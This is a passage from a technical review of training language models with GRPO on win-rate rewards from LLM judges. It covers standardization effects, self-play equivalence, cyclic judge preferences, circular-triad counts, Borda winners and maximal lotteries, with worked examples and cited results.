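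The length rule in SERL, the self-judging method of Ou and colleagues, has a similar effect. A vote counts only if the winner's length is close to the loser's, so an answer of unusual length reduces the number of wins that both it and the other answers in its group can get. The other answers' lost wins lower the group mean that GRPO subtracts, which weakens the rule's penalty on the unusual answer.

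Yang and colleagues add up points over several brackets and rescale them so that the group's lowest total becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With eight answers and one bracket, the scaled rewards are always 1, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and four zeros. With two brackets, they vary. If each answer wins as many matches in the second bracket as in the first, the totals are 6, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the scaled rewards average 0.29. If every answer that wins a match in one bracket loses its first match in the other, the totals are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the scaled rewards average 0.38.

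GRPO's standardization undoes this rescaling unless another reward, such as the bonus of 1 for correct formatting, also varies within the group. In the first of these two groups, that bonus is worth as much as six match wins, and in the second only two. The penalty for a formatting error therefore depends on how decisively the other answers in the group won and lost.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

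Most implementations of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which the identity leaves out. If the judge ranks every group consistently and without ties, the win rates have the same standard deviation in every group, so dividing by it only changes the step size. Ties, cycles and averaged votes make the win rates bunch together in some groups, and the division increases those groups' weight.

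Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse how this affects the final model. They look for stationary policies, which further training would leave unchanged because the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In very large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's weight β by σ. The penalty therefore weakens as the model settles on one answer and σ shrinks.

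They work out the result for a question with only two possible answers, a and b. Let γ be the judge's margin, the probability that it prefers a to b minus the probability that it prefers b to a. For groups of two, the trained model gives answer a with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\Big(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^2 + \frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)$$

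where π_ref(a) is its probability in the reference model. Without the division, the advantages in a group of two are ±1/2 instead of ±1, which has the same effect as halving γ. Since the expected advantage of a win rate doesn't depend on K, that result holds for every group size. The table applies their analysis to win rates, with a reference model that gives both answers equally often and β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a widely used training library.

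| How often the judge prefers a | Mean subtracted only, any K | Also divided, K = 2 | Also divided, very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 91% | 99.96% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.96% |

In very large groups, the size of the judge's margin no longer matters. The gap between the two answers' win rates and the standard deviation are both proportional to the margin, so dividing one by the other cancels it. A judge that slightly prefers a then pushes the model toward a as strongly as one that almost always prefers it. Real groups fall between the last two columns, because random variation in the verdicts adds to the standard deviation and keeps it from shrinking in proportion to the margin.

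The figures also depend on the form of the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty behaves like a reversed version of the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between two models. With the usual version, a 60% judge and groups of two would produce a model that gives answer *a* 99.3% of the time instead of 91%.

### Groups of two

With K = 2, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the order of the two rewards. The higher one gets an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, while equal rewards both get 0. Pointwise scores of 0.81 and 0.80 therefore train the model exactly as a pairwise verdict for the first answer would. The choice between a pointwise and a pairwise judge matters only because one may be more accurate at identifying the better answer.

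Vojnovic and Yun point out that the reward part of the objective then equals, up to constants, the payoff in Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two models, each rewarded when the judge prefers its answer to the other's. Standard GRPO with groups of two therefore trains the model against its own recent output, even if the rewards come from a pointwise scorer. The two methods use different penalties, so they can produce different models.

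Adding other rewards works badly at this group size. When the judge picks a winner, that answer scores 1 point more than the loser. If the judge never declares a tie, a length penalty that separates the two answers by less than 1 cannot change which total is higher, so it has no effect after the division. With a format reward of 1, a badly formatted winner and a well-formatted loser have equal totals, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

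### A defect or self-play

Gao and colleagues write that the designer of a group-dependent reward might want to credit an answer with its total effect on the group, or with its own reward while holding its groupmates fixed. They argue that in either case the designer wouldn't want to reward an answer for lowering its groupmates' rewards, and that GRPO serves neither purpose because its weight on the externality is always negative.

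This argument is persuasive for diversity and coverage methods, because researchers judge them by the variety of a whole set of answers. It doesn't apply to pure win rates, because the same comparison that raises one answer's win rate lowers a groupmate's. The negative weight therefore rewards nothing that the win rate doesn't already reward, and GRPO does what the second kind of designer wants. Gao and colleagues themselves note that Wang and colleagues evaluate the quality of individual images, not of sets.

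In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) deliberately make the reward depend on the model's other attempts, defining an attempt's reward as the share of them that it beats. They start from a game in which two models each try to produce the preferred behaviour. They prove that one model is enough, which matters because training two against each other is often unstable and takes twice the memory. If both models start out identical and learn by the same rule, they stay identical, because one's gain is the other's loss and so each faces the same problem and makes the same change. A single model playing against its own attempts therefore learns what the pair would have learned.

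Swamy and colleagues aim for a minimax winner, a mixture of behaviours that no alternative beats more than half the time on average. On this view, a moving standard is an advantage. They compare it to a curriculum, since the model always faces opponents at its own level. An average reward that stays at one half is not a defect either, because a model playing itself wins half the time on average.

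The two papers disagree less about win rates than their wording suggests. If the trainer subtracts the group mean and uses no other reward, the expected GRPO update is the self-play update. The papers still disagree about whether beating the current model is the right goal. That goal is acceptable for a trainer who wants the judge's favourite answer to each prompt, but not for one who wants eight usefully different answers, because win rates don't reward variety, with or without the group mean.

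Swamy and colleagues tested their self-play method on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, and left language models to later work. They compared each new attempt with a stored queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This works only when every attempt is at the same task; with varied prompts, a trainer has to sample several answers to each, as GRPO does. When the verdicts followed a true underlying reward, self-play matched or beat a method that learned a reward model from the same kind of comparisons and updated it throughout training. When some verdicts were reversed at random, self-play did as well as the reward-model method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues had expected this weakness, because a reward model averages out errors over many comparisons, while self-play uses each verdict directly in the reward.

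## What a judge with cyclic preferences does to the advantages

A round robin gives every answer a win rate, even when the judge's verdicts don't fit a ranking. If the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, GRPO still turns the scores into advantages and updates the model. The harm depends mainly on which pairs the judge compares and whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### A cycle above a weaker answer

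Suppose A, B and C form this cycle and all three beat a fourth answer, D. In a round robin, A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, so their win rates are 2/3 and D's is 0. The mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.289, which gives advantages of 0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D.

In a round robin, a cycle among A, B and C produces the same advantages as ties between them, with each tie counted as half a win for both sides. This is sensible, since the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of the three.

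A knockout bracket always produces a winner. Four answers can be drawn in three ways, and the table shows the advantages when the reward is the number of matches won.

| First-round matches | Winner | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | C | 0.30 | −0.90 | 1.51 | −0.90 |
| A–C and B–D | B | −0.90 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| A–D and B–C | A | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.90 |

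The answer that meets D in the first round wins the bracket, because the other two play each other and it beats the winner of that match. Averaged over the three possible draws, A, B and C are equal again. But a bracket uses only one draw per group, and a model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so later draws are unlikely to correct the error for that answer.

Seeding makes the winner depend on the anchor instead of the random draw. In the seeded bracket of Zhang and colleagues, the top seed meets the bottom seed, so if D is the bottom seed, the top seed wins the bracket. If the anchor is A, only C beats it, so C should get the top seed and win. If the anchor is B, A should win instead.

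### Rock, paper, scissors

In the second example, every answer belongs to one of three types, and the judge follows the rules of rock-paper-scissors. Two answers of the same type tie. In a group of two rocks, one paper and one scissors, the scissors answer beats the paper and loses to both rocks, so its win rate is 1/3. If the group has two papers and one rock instead, the scissors answer beats both papers and its win rate is 2/3. The standard deviation of the win rates is only 0.118 in either group, so the scissors answer's advantage moves from −1.41 to +1.41.

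| Group | Each rock | Each paper | Each scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks, one paper, one scissors | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Two papers, one rock, one scissors | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Two scissors, one rock, one paper | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

An answer's advantage can also change sign under a judge with a consistent order, if its groupmates get better or worse. But such a judge always gives the better of two answers in a group the higher win rate. Under the cyclic judge, the answer with the highest advantage in each row loses its direct comparison with the answer with the lowest. In the first row, for example, training favours paper over scissors, although the judge prefers scissors.

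If the model writes the three types equally often, each type wins half the time on average and the expected advantages are all zero. But in a single group of four, the advantages are all zero only when all four answers are of the same type, which happens in about one group in 27. In the other 26, GRPO makes some answers more likely and others less likely, even though no type is better on average. If the model writes more paper than rock, scissors has a positive expected advantage, and the favored type can change as training changes the mix.

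### Counting circular triads

Any cycle among firm verdicts, however long, contains a circular triad, a cycle of just three answers. Kendall and Babington Smith, who studied the reliability of human judges, showed that the number of circular triads follows from the win counts alone. If answer i has s_i wins, the number is

$$T = \frac{K(K-1)(2K-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

The formula holds because every triad without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two. An answer with s_i wins beats both others in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triads. Summing this over all answers gives the number of triads without a cycle, and subtracting that sum from the total number of triads gives the number of circular ones. In the first example, the formula gives 7 − 12/2 = 1 circular triad.

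A group of K responses can contain at most K(K² − 4)/24 cyclic triads when K is even and K(K² − 1)/24 when K is odd. For a group of eight, that is 20 of the 56 triads. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone who ranks cases with a language model first compute Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cyclic triads and T_max is the maximum above. The coefficient is 1 when the verdicts form a perfect order and 0 when they are as cyclic as possible. Computing it after a round robin takes no further judge calls.

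Ties create other contradictions, as when A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four triads among four answers can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, compared with at most two when they are not. All four are inconsistent, for example, when A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. Every win rate is then 1/2 and every advantage is zero.

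### How cycles shrink the spread and division restores it

The total number of wins is fixed, so the formula for T also gives the variance of the win counts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \frac{K^2-1}{12} - \frac{2T}{K}$$

Each circular triad lowers the variance by 2/K, because cycles move win counts towards the middle. Without further processing this would be a useful safeguard, since groups with contradictory verdicts would have smaller advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the safeguard. For groups of eight with firm verdicts:

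| Circular triads | Standard deviation of win counts | Advantage gained by one extra win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With 20 circular triads, four answers have 4 wins and four have 3. Their win rates, 4/7 and 3/7, are only 0.07 above and below the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of +1 and −1. If an answer with 4 wins had lost a comparison it won against an answer with 3, the two would have exchanged advantages. A single verdict can therefore decide whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and the effect is about as strong as in a group that the judge ranked perfectly.

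This need not happen when a group has an odd number of answers. With seven answers and the maximum of 14 circular triads, every answer has 3 wins, so the standard deviation is zero and there is no difference in wins to magnify.

A trainer can keep the safeguard by subtracting the mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Another option is to always divide by the standard deviation of a perfectly ordered group, which is 0.327 for the win rates of eight answers. This leaves the advantages of perfectly ordered groups unchanged and reduces those in the most cyclic group from ±1 to ±0.22. Neither option helps when the reward depends on rank or on progress through a bracket, because the rewards then have the same spread in every group, however contradictory the verdicts are.

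### The ranking part and the cyclic part

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, describe a method now known as HodgeRank, which separates the part of a win matrix that fits a ranking from the part that does not. It starts from the margins m_ij = w_ij − w_ji, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It then looks for one score per answer such that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the margins, in the sense of least squares:

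$$m_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}$$

Here s_i is the score of answer i, no longer its win count. The differences s_i − s_j are the ranking part, and the remainders c_ij are the cyclic part. If the judge has compared every pair, the best scores are simply the row averages, counting each answer's margin against itself as zero:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j m_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j c_{ij} = 0$$

The second equation shows why a round robin handles cycles well. An answer's win rate depends only on the sum of its row, and the cyclic part of every row sums to zero. In the first example, the scores are 1/4 for A, B and C and −3/4 for D. The ranking part puts A, B and C level with each other and a full win ahead of D. The cyclic part contains only the cycle, from which each of the three gains 1 in one comparison and loses 1 in another.

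An incomplete schedule can include an answer's win in the cycle but leave out its loss. If A plays D and B plays C in the first round, A beats B in the final and never meets C, which would beat it. The cyclic part then adds 1 to A's total and subtracts 1 from C's. C and D each lose their only match, so they tie, although the judge would pick C over D.

Fitting scores to the matches played doesn't solve this, even though HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry fit of Zhou and colleagues can both handle missing pairs. In this draw, A beat D, A beat B, and B beat C, each by a margin of 1. Scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and D, and −1 for C match all three results exactly, so the fit puts C below D and shows no inconsistency. The K − 1 matches of a single knockout never form a loop, so a knockout can't cancel a cycle or reveal one.

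A fixed baseline has the same weakness. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 language models by their win rates against a baseline model, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round robin raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4% after correction for answer length. These rankings average over hundreds of prompts. GRPO ranks the answers to each prompt separately, so it has far fewer verdicts over which errors can cancel.

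Even a perfectly consistent judge produces a nonzero cyclic part. Firm verdicts give the best answer the same margin over the second-best as over the worst, and no set of scores can match all the margins. As Jiang and colleagues note, the three margins around a triad add up to 1 or −1 if its verdicts are consistent, and to 3 or −3 if they form a cycle. In a perfectly ordered group of eight, the cyclic part accounts for a quarter of the sum of squared margins. A trainer who uses this share as a warning sign should compare it with a quarter rather than zero.

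Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found that a standard reward model, which gives each answer a single score, did no better than guessing on cyclic preferences. Their alternative gives each answer the coordinates of a point in space and computes the preference between two answers from their positions. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle. This model processes each answer only once, and it reproduced cyclic preferences almost perfectly. In a full round robin, though, those three answers would still get equal win rates, so modelling the cycle accurately matters only for methods that use individual verdicts.

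### Noise and real cycles

Circular triads can appear even if the judge has a consistent order of preference, because it makes mistakes. Suppose that each verdict follows the true order with probability p, independently of the others. Three answers can form a cycle in two directions. One requires two correct verdicts and one error, and the other requires one correct verdict and two errors, so the total probability is

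$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

This agrees with the result for the same model in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026). A judge that is wrong 20% of the time makes 16% of triads circular, or about 9 of the 56 in a group of eight. A judge that flips a coin makes 25% circular, or 14. The rate therefore ranges from 0% for a perfect judge to 25% for a coin flip, and 16% is closer to the coin flip.

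We can't tell from the rate of cycles alone what causes them. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also describe a rock-paper-scissors model with three equally common types, in which a coin flip settles comparisons within a type. Three random answers are all of different types with probability 2/9, and then they always form a cycle. They are all of the same type with probability 1/9, and then they form a cycle a quarter of the time. The total probability of a cycle is exactly 25%, the same as for a judge that flips a coin every time.

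If a trainer repeated the comparisons, one judge's coin flips would change, but the other's cycles between types would stay. Jiang and colleagues stress that lasting cycles need not be errors, and that even one person can have them when weighing several criteria. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three answers, one the most rigorous, one the most vivid and one the richest. In each comparison, the judge picks the answer that is better on two of the three criteria.

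A low rate of circular triads doesn't prove that a judge is good either, since a biased judge can be perfectly consistent. A judge that always picks the answer shown first produces no cycles if the program always shows the answers in the order the model wrote them. Pokharel and colleagues make the same point with a judge that ranks the answers at random and bases all its verdicts on that ranking. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes completely from one run to the next.

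In one study, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models compared cases for homelessness services and emergency care. The study measured consistency within a run and agreement between runs separately. LLaMA's verdicts were always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

### How often judge models contradict themselves

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the AlpacaEval prompts. They took answers from three models at a time and checked whether the three pairwise verdicts on each prompt were consistent. The judge compared each pair twice in each order, and they averaged its probabilities, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Their measure of inconsistency includes both cycles and contradictions that involve ties. The table also shows the rates without this tie band.

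| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | Without tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, contradictions were most common when all three models were close in quality. That setting is the most relevant to GRPO, because its answers all come from one model and may be even closer in quality. Even there, true cycles make up less than 3% of cases. Both judges date from 2023, and stronger judges may be more consistent.

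A low rate can be misleading, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's results show. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of its three verdicts. Averaging the two orders left many pairs near one half, which explains the high rates with the tie band. Xu and colleagues suspect that there were few cycles without the tie band because other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, decided the verdicts once the position bias had cancelled out.

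Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but their measure counts every answer that belongs to a cycle of any length. The judge compared answers from seven models to each question. If swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict, the pair counted as a tie, and a tie could complete a cycle.

This measure can be high even when nearly all the verdicts fit a single ranking. If seven answers are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven lie on one cycle and the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triads are circular. If the first and last tie instead, the measure is still 100%, and no triad is circular in the strict sense. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with the low rates that Xu and colleagues found, and we can infer little from it about how much cycles distort the win rates.

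### Order swapping, votes, soft verdicts and ties

Position bias is the easiest cause of cycles to treat. If a judge always picks the answer shown first and the program shuffles the order, its verdicts are random and a quarter of triads are circular on average. Judging each pair in both orders turns all of this judge's verdicts into ties. Xu and colleagues found that judging both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction when all three models were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased the measured rate of contradictions because it produced so many ties.

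Their data also show few contradictions once position bias is excluded. When all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 68 of 805 prompts. On 67 of these, at least one verdict changed with the order of the responses. The other was the only contradiction among the 217 prompts where no verdict changed. Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but stable cycles were very rare for this judge and these models.

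Repeated votes reduce random errors and can help distinguish noise from real cycles. The table shows how often three answers form a circular triad if each vote is wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides.

| Votes per pair | The judge has a true order | The judge has a real cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 83.6% |

If circular triads become less common with more votes, most of them were noise, but if they become more common, the judge's preferences are probably cyclic. The test needs independent errors, so it doesn't work for a judge that repeats the same mistake every time. It also takes three to five times as many judge calls, but a trainer can run it on a small sample of groups and compare only some of the pairs in each. Pokharel and colleagues show that when pairs are chosen at random, the rate of circular triads among those whose three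 pairs have all been compared is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. Comparing half the pairs in a group of eight gives about seven such triads.

With soft probabilities, the scores reflect the judge's uncertainty. If the rock-paper-scissors judge preferred the winning type with a probability of only 0.6, the scissors answer in a group with two rocks and a paper would have a win rate of 0.47 instead of 0.33. Its advantage after subtracting the mean would shrink from −0.17 to −0.03. But dividing by the standard deviation would bring it back to −1.41, so soft probabilities only help when combined with one of the changes to the division described above.

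Changing the prompt had mixed results. Xu and colleagues tried six prompts on the three closely matched models, with these numbers of contradictions among the 805 prompts:

| Instructions to the judge | With tie band | Without tie band |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a winner | 68 | 23 |
| Use a checklist | 64 | 23 |
| Reason first | 153 | 47 |
| Reason first, with a checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Reason first, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
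| Reason first, with a checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 |

When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before giving a verdict, it was less sensitive to the order of the answers, but its contradictions more than doubled, possibly because reasoning makes the judge more certain of each verdict. If the verdicts from the two orders then disagree, their average is close to one half, and it either counts as a tie or falls on one side by chance.

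Allowing ties also tends to raise the measured rate of contradictions. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Max's average rose from 68% to 77% with ties allowed. Much of this increase may come from the definition, because ties make more kinds of contradiction possible. The higher rate is therefore a weak reason to forbid ties.

Another remedy, which takes more compute, is to train the judge. Yu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, ranked the answers within each cycle by their number of wins, and discarded the roughly 20% of verdicts that conflicted with the resulting order. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on the remaining verdicts scored 50.50% on their measure, compared with 64.28% for one trained on all of them. But filtering raised the judge's agreement with human annotators only from 66.5% to 67.1%. SERL's consistency reward has a similar aim to this filtering.

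## Where training leads when preferences are cyclic

The result of training over many updates depends on where the opponents come from. If they come from a fixed source, such as a stored set of answers from an older model, each answer's expected reward stays the same throughout training, and the model moves towards the answer with the highest Borda score against that source. If they come from the current model, as in a round robin, each update changes the opponents and therefore the answers' expected rewards in the next update.

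With the rock-paper-scissors judge, if the model writes rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the expected win rates are 0.45 for rock, 0.65 for paper and 0.40 for scissors, counting ties as half a win. If the trainer stores this mix and draws all opponents from it, paper keeps its 0.65 and the model learns to write only paper. A model that always wrote scissors would then beat it every time, but scissors still earns only 0.40 against the stored mix. If the opponents instead come from the current model, paper's reward falls as paper spreads, until training favours scissors.

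### Reward models and the Borda winner

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses fixed opponents. Developers fit a reward model to a set of comparisons and train the language model on the reward model's scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores.

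Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. With equally common answers, the best-fitting rewards r make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one:

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

The sum on the left is the same increasing function of r_a for every answer, so a higher Borda score on the right means a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. They add a small penalty on squared scores to guarantee a unique best fit. Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution of answers and measure the Borda score against that distribution. Real reward models have limited data, and one network has to score every answer, so the result describes them only approximately. Halpern and colleagues also report that a restricted reward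 model can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

### A narrow winner

The Borda winner can differ from the answer that beats every rival, even without a cycle. If the judge picks A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51% of the time, and B over C every time, then A beats both rivals but B has the highest Borda score.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Borda score against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
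| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.507 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.663 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.330 |

B leads only because C is included. Without C, A would score 0.505 and B 0.495. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards for this table put B 0.71 above A, which implies that B beats A 67% of the time, although the judge slightly prefers A. Labelling each pair by majority vote before fitting the rewards would put A above B, because A wins both of its matches.

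With opponents from the current model, the result depends on how often the model still writes C. If c is C's share, the difference in expected win rate is

$$p(A) - p(B) = 0.01 - 0.5c$$

B has a higher reward than A while C's share is above 2%, and a lower one below that. Training can therefore end at A, which beats every rival.

Training may take a long time to settle on A. In the simplest form of self-play, each update multiplies an answer's share by e^{ηp}, where p is its current win rate and η is the step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Starting from equal shares and taking small steps, by the time C drops to 2%, A has 36% and B has 62%. A takes nearly seven times as long as that to reach 50%, and about fifty times as long to reach 99%. In groups of eight, the noise in each win rate is also far larger than A's lead of 0.01. That lead would be twice its standard error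 only after roughly 3,000 rollouts of each answer. A run of ordinary length could easily stop while the model still mostly writes B.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested a similar case by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour. Two of five simulated voters ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red is the Borda winner, but a majority prefers blue to each of the others. The model almost always answered red after training on a reward model, and blue after training on win rates among its own samples.

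### Rock, paper, scissors over many updates

For the rock-paper-scissors judge, a type's expected advantage is half the difference between the share of the type it beats and the share of the type that beats it. The table shows the results of the self-play update with η = 2, starting from the shares above. Each row after the first shows an update at which paper, scissors or rock peaks.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
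|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 4 updates | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| After 8 updates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| After 13 updates | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average over all 14 policies | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Each peak in the shares is higher than the last. The three advantages add up to zero, so multiplying each share by its update factor leaves the product of the shares unchanged. The shares then add up to more than 1 unless all three are equal, so rescaling them to add up to 1 reduces the product. The product is largest when the shares are equal, so a falling product means that the model is moving away from an even mix. With very small steps, the shares follow a closed loop instead of spiralling outwards.

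GRPO follows a somewhat different path. Gao and colleagues show that, for a model with one adjustable logit per answer, the expected change in an answer's logit is proportional to the answer's share times its advantage, so rare answers change more slowly than in this example. With very small steps, this path is also a closed loop.

### Why no objective explains the update

Win-rate training generally has no objective that each update improves, although training is usually pictured that way. Gao and colleagues prove this by showing that the update lacks a symmetry that gradients have. If the update followed the gradient of a function of the shares, and more rock raised the reward for paper, then more paper would have to raise the reward for rock by the same amount. Under win rates, more paper lowers the reward for rock. Gao and colleagues call this asymmetric part of the update rotational.

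HodgeRank splits the judge's margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part. If the margins are exact differences between scores, training raises the model's average score, but any cyclic part adds rotation.

Rotation does not always make training cycle. Even a perfectly consistent judge has a cyclic part, but training still moves toward its top-ranked answer. In the example with a narrow winner, A's share rises throughout training if the steps are small, so it can measure progress even though the update is not the gradient of that share. No such measure exists for the rock-paper-scissors loop, because the model returns to its starting point, so any measure of it must return to its starting value and cannot rise throughout.

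Every model in the table beats the one from the update before, but the model after 13 updates wins only 46% of the time against the starting model and 35% against the model after 4 updates. Win rates against a fixed test opponent can also be misleading, because they depend on when training stops. Against an opponent that always writes rock, the win rate rises from 55% at the start to 69% after 4 updates, falls to 18% after 8, and rises to 49% after 13.

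### Maximal lotteries

If no answer beats all the others, a trainer can aim for a mixture of answers instead. One candidate is the minimax winner of Swamy and colleagues, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. No answer beats this mix π* on average:

$$P(\pi^* \succ y) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

Such a mix always exists. If one answer beats every rival, the maximal lottery consists of that answer alone, so it picks A in the example above. If three answers beat each other in a cycle and all beat a fourth, the lottery gives each of the three a probability of one third and the fourth a probability of zero.

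In a three-way cycle, each answer's weight in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two. If the judge picks paper over rock only 60% of the time but always picks rock over scissors and scissors over paper, the lottery has about 45% rock, 45% paper and 9% scissors. Scissors gets the least weight because the match between rock and paper is the closest.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries because these lotteries respect majorities and do not change when someone adds an irrelevant option. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an exact copy of an answer leaves the lottery's outcome unchanged, but adding a near-copy can alter it, however close the copy is. This limit matters for language models because they produce many near-copies.

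A welfare argument also favors maximal lotteries over the Borda winner. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a parameter s sets how sharply they respond to differences in utility. Halpern and colleagues survey results on how far the chosen policy's average utility can fall short of the best possible. For large s, the best possible average is at most about s/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about s. These worst-case results don't show how much a typical group of people would lose.

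The argument for mixing is strongest when a cycle comes from disagreement between people. A fixed winner would leave some of them dissatisfied every time, while a mixture satisfies each group some of the time. If the cycle comes from one judge model's inconsistency, there are no groups to treat fairly. Mixing still avoids an arbitrary choice, but correcting the judge may be more useful.

### The average policy and the last one

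The use of win rates as a reward goes back to Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a method by Swamy and colleagues. Their main theorem concerns the average of all the policies produced during training, and it applies to any learning rule with vanishing regret. Regret is the gap between the total reward the rule received and the total that the best fixed choice would have received against the same opponents. If the regret after T updates is Reg(T), the average policy is within 2Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner.

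The central step of the proof uses the fact that a model playing itself always has an expected margin of zero. Low regret therefore means that no fixed answer would have beaten the sequence of policies by much on average. Beating that sequence on average is the same as beating the average policy, so no fixed answer beats the average policy by much either. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the best reply to the average policy wins 55% of the time, compared with 89% for the best reply to the policy after 13 updates.

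To use the average policy, a developer would have to save every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the networks' weights does not generally give the same result. Developers usually release a single late version, which the theorem does not cover. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that did best on validation data, rather than the average or the last one.

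Swamy and colleagues prove faster convergence when one option beats all the others by more than some margin and none of the others beats another by more than that margin. The example with a narrow winner fails the second condition, because A wins by 2 points in 100 and B beats C by all 100.

In one of their own experiments, they trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences over where it ended up. Each direction lost to the one 45 degrees ahead of it, and among positions in the same direction the judge preferred those further from the centre. The minimax winner spreads its end points evenly around a circle. During training, the robot's end point swept round full circles, which matches that target on average, but it never settled in one place.

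Other learning rules can make the last policy converge. Optimistic methods assume that the next change in the rewards will match the most recent one, so they replace the current win rate p_t with p_t + (p_t − p_{t−1}). In rock-paper-scissors, with steps half as large as in the table, this makes the policy spiral inward near the centre instead of outward. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, 2025) proves that the last policy of an optimistic method converges quickly, after an initial period, if some maximal lottery gives every answer a positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but adding a single answer that loses to all three would break it. The condition is unlikely to hold exactly for a language model, because most of the texts it could write are bad answers.

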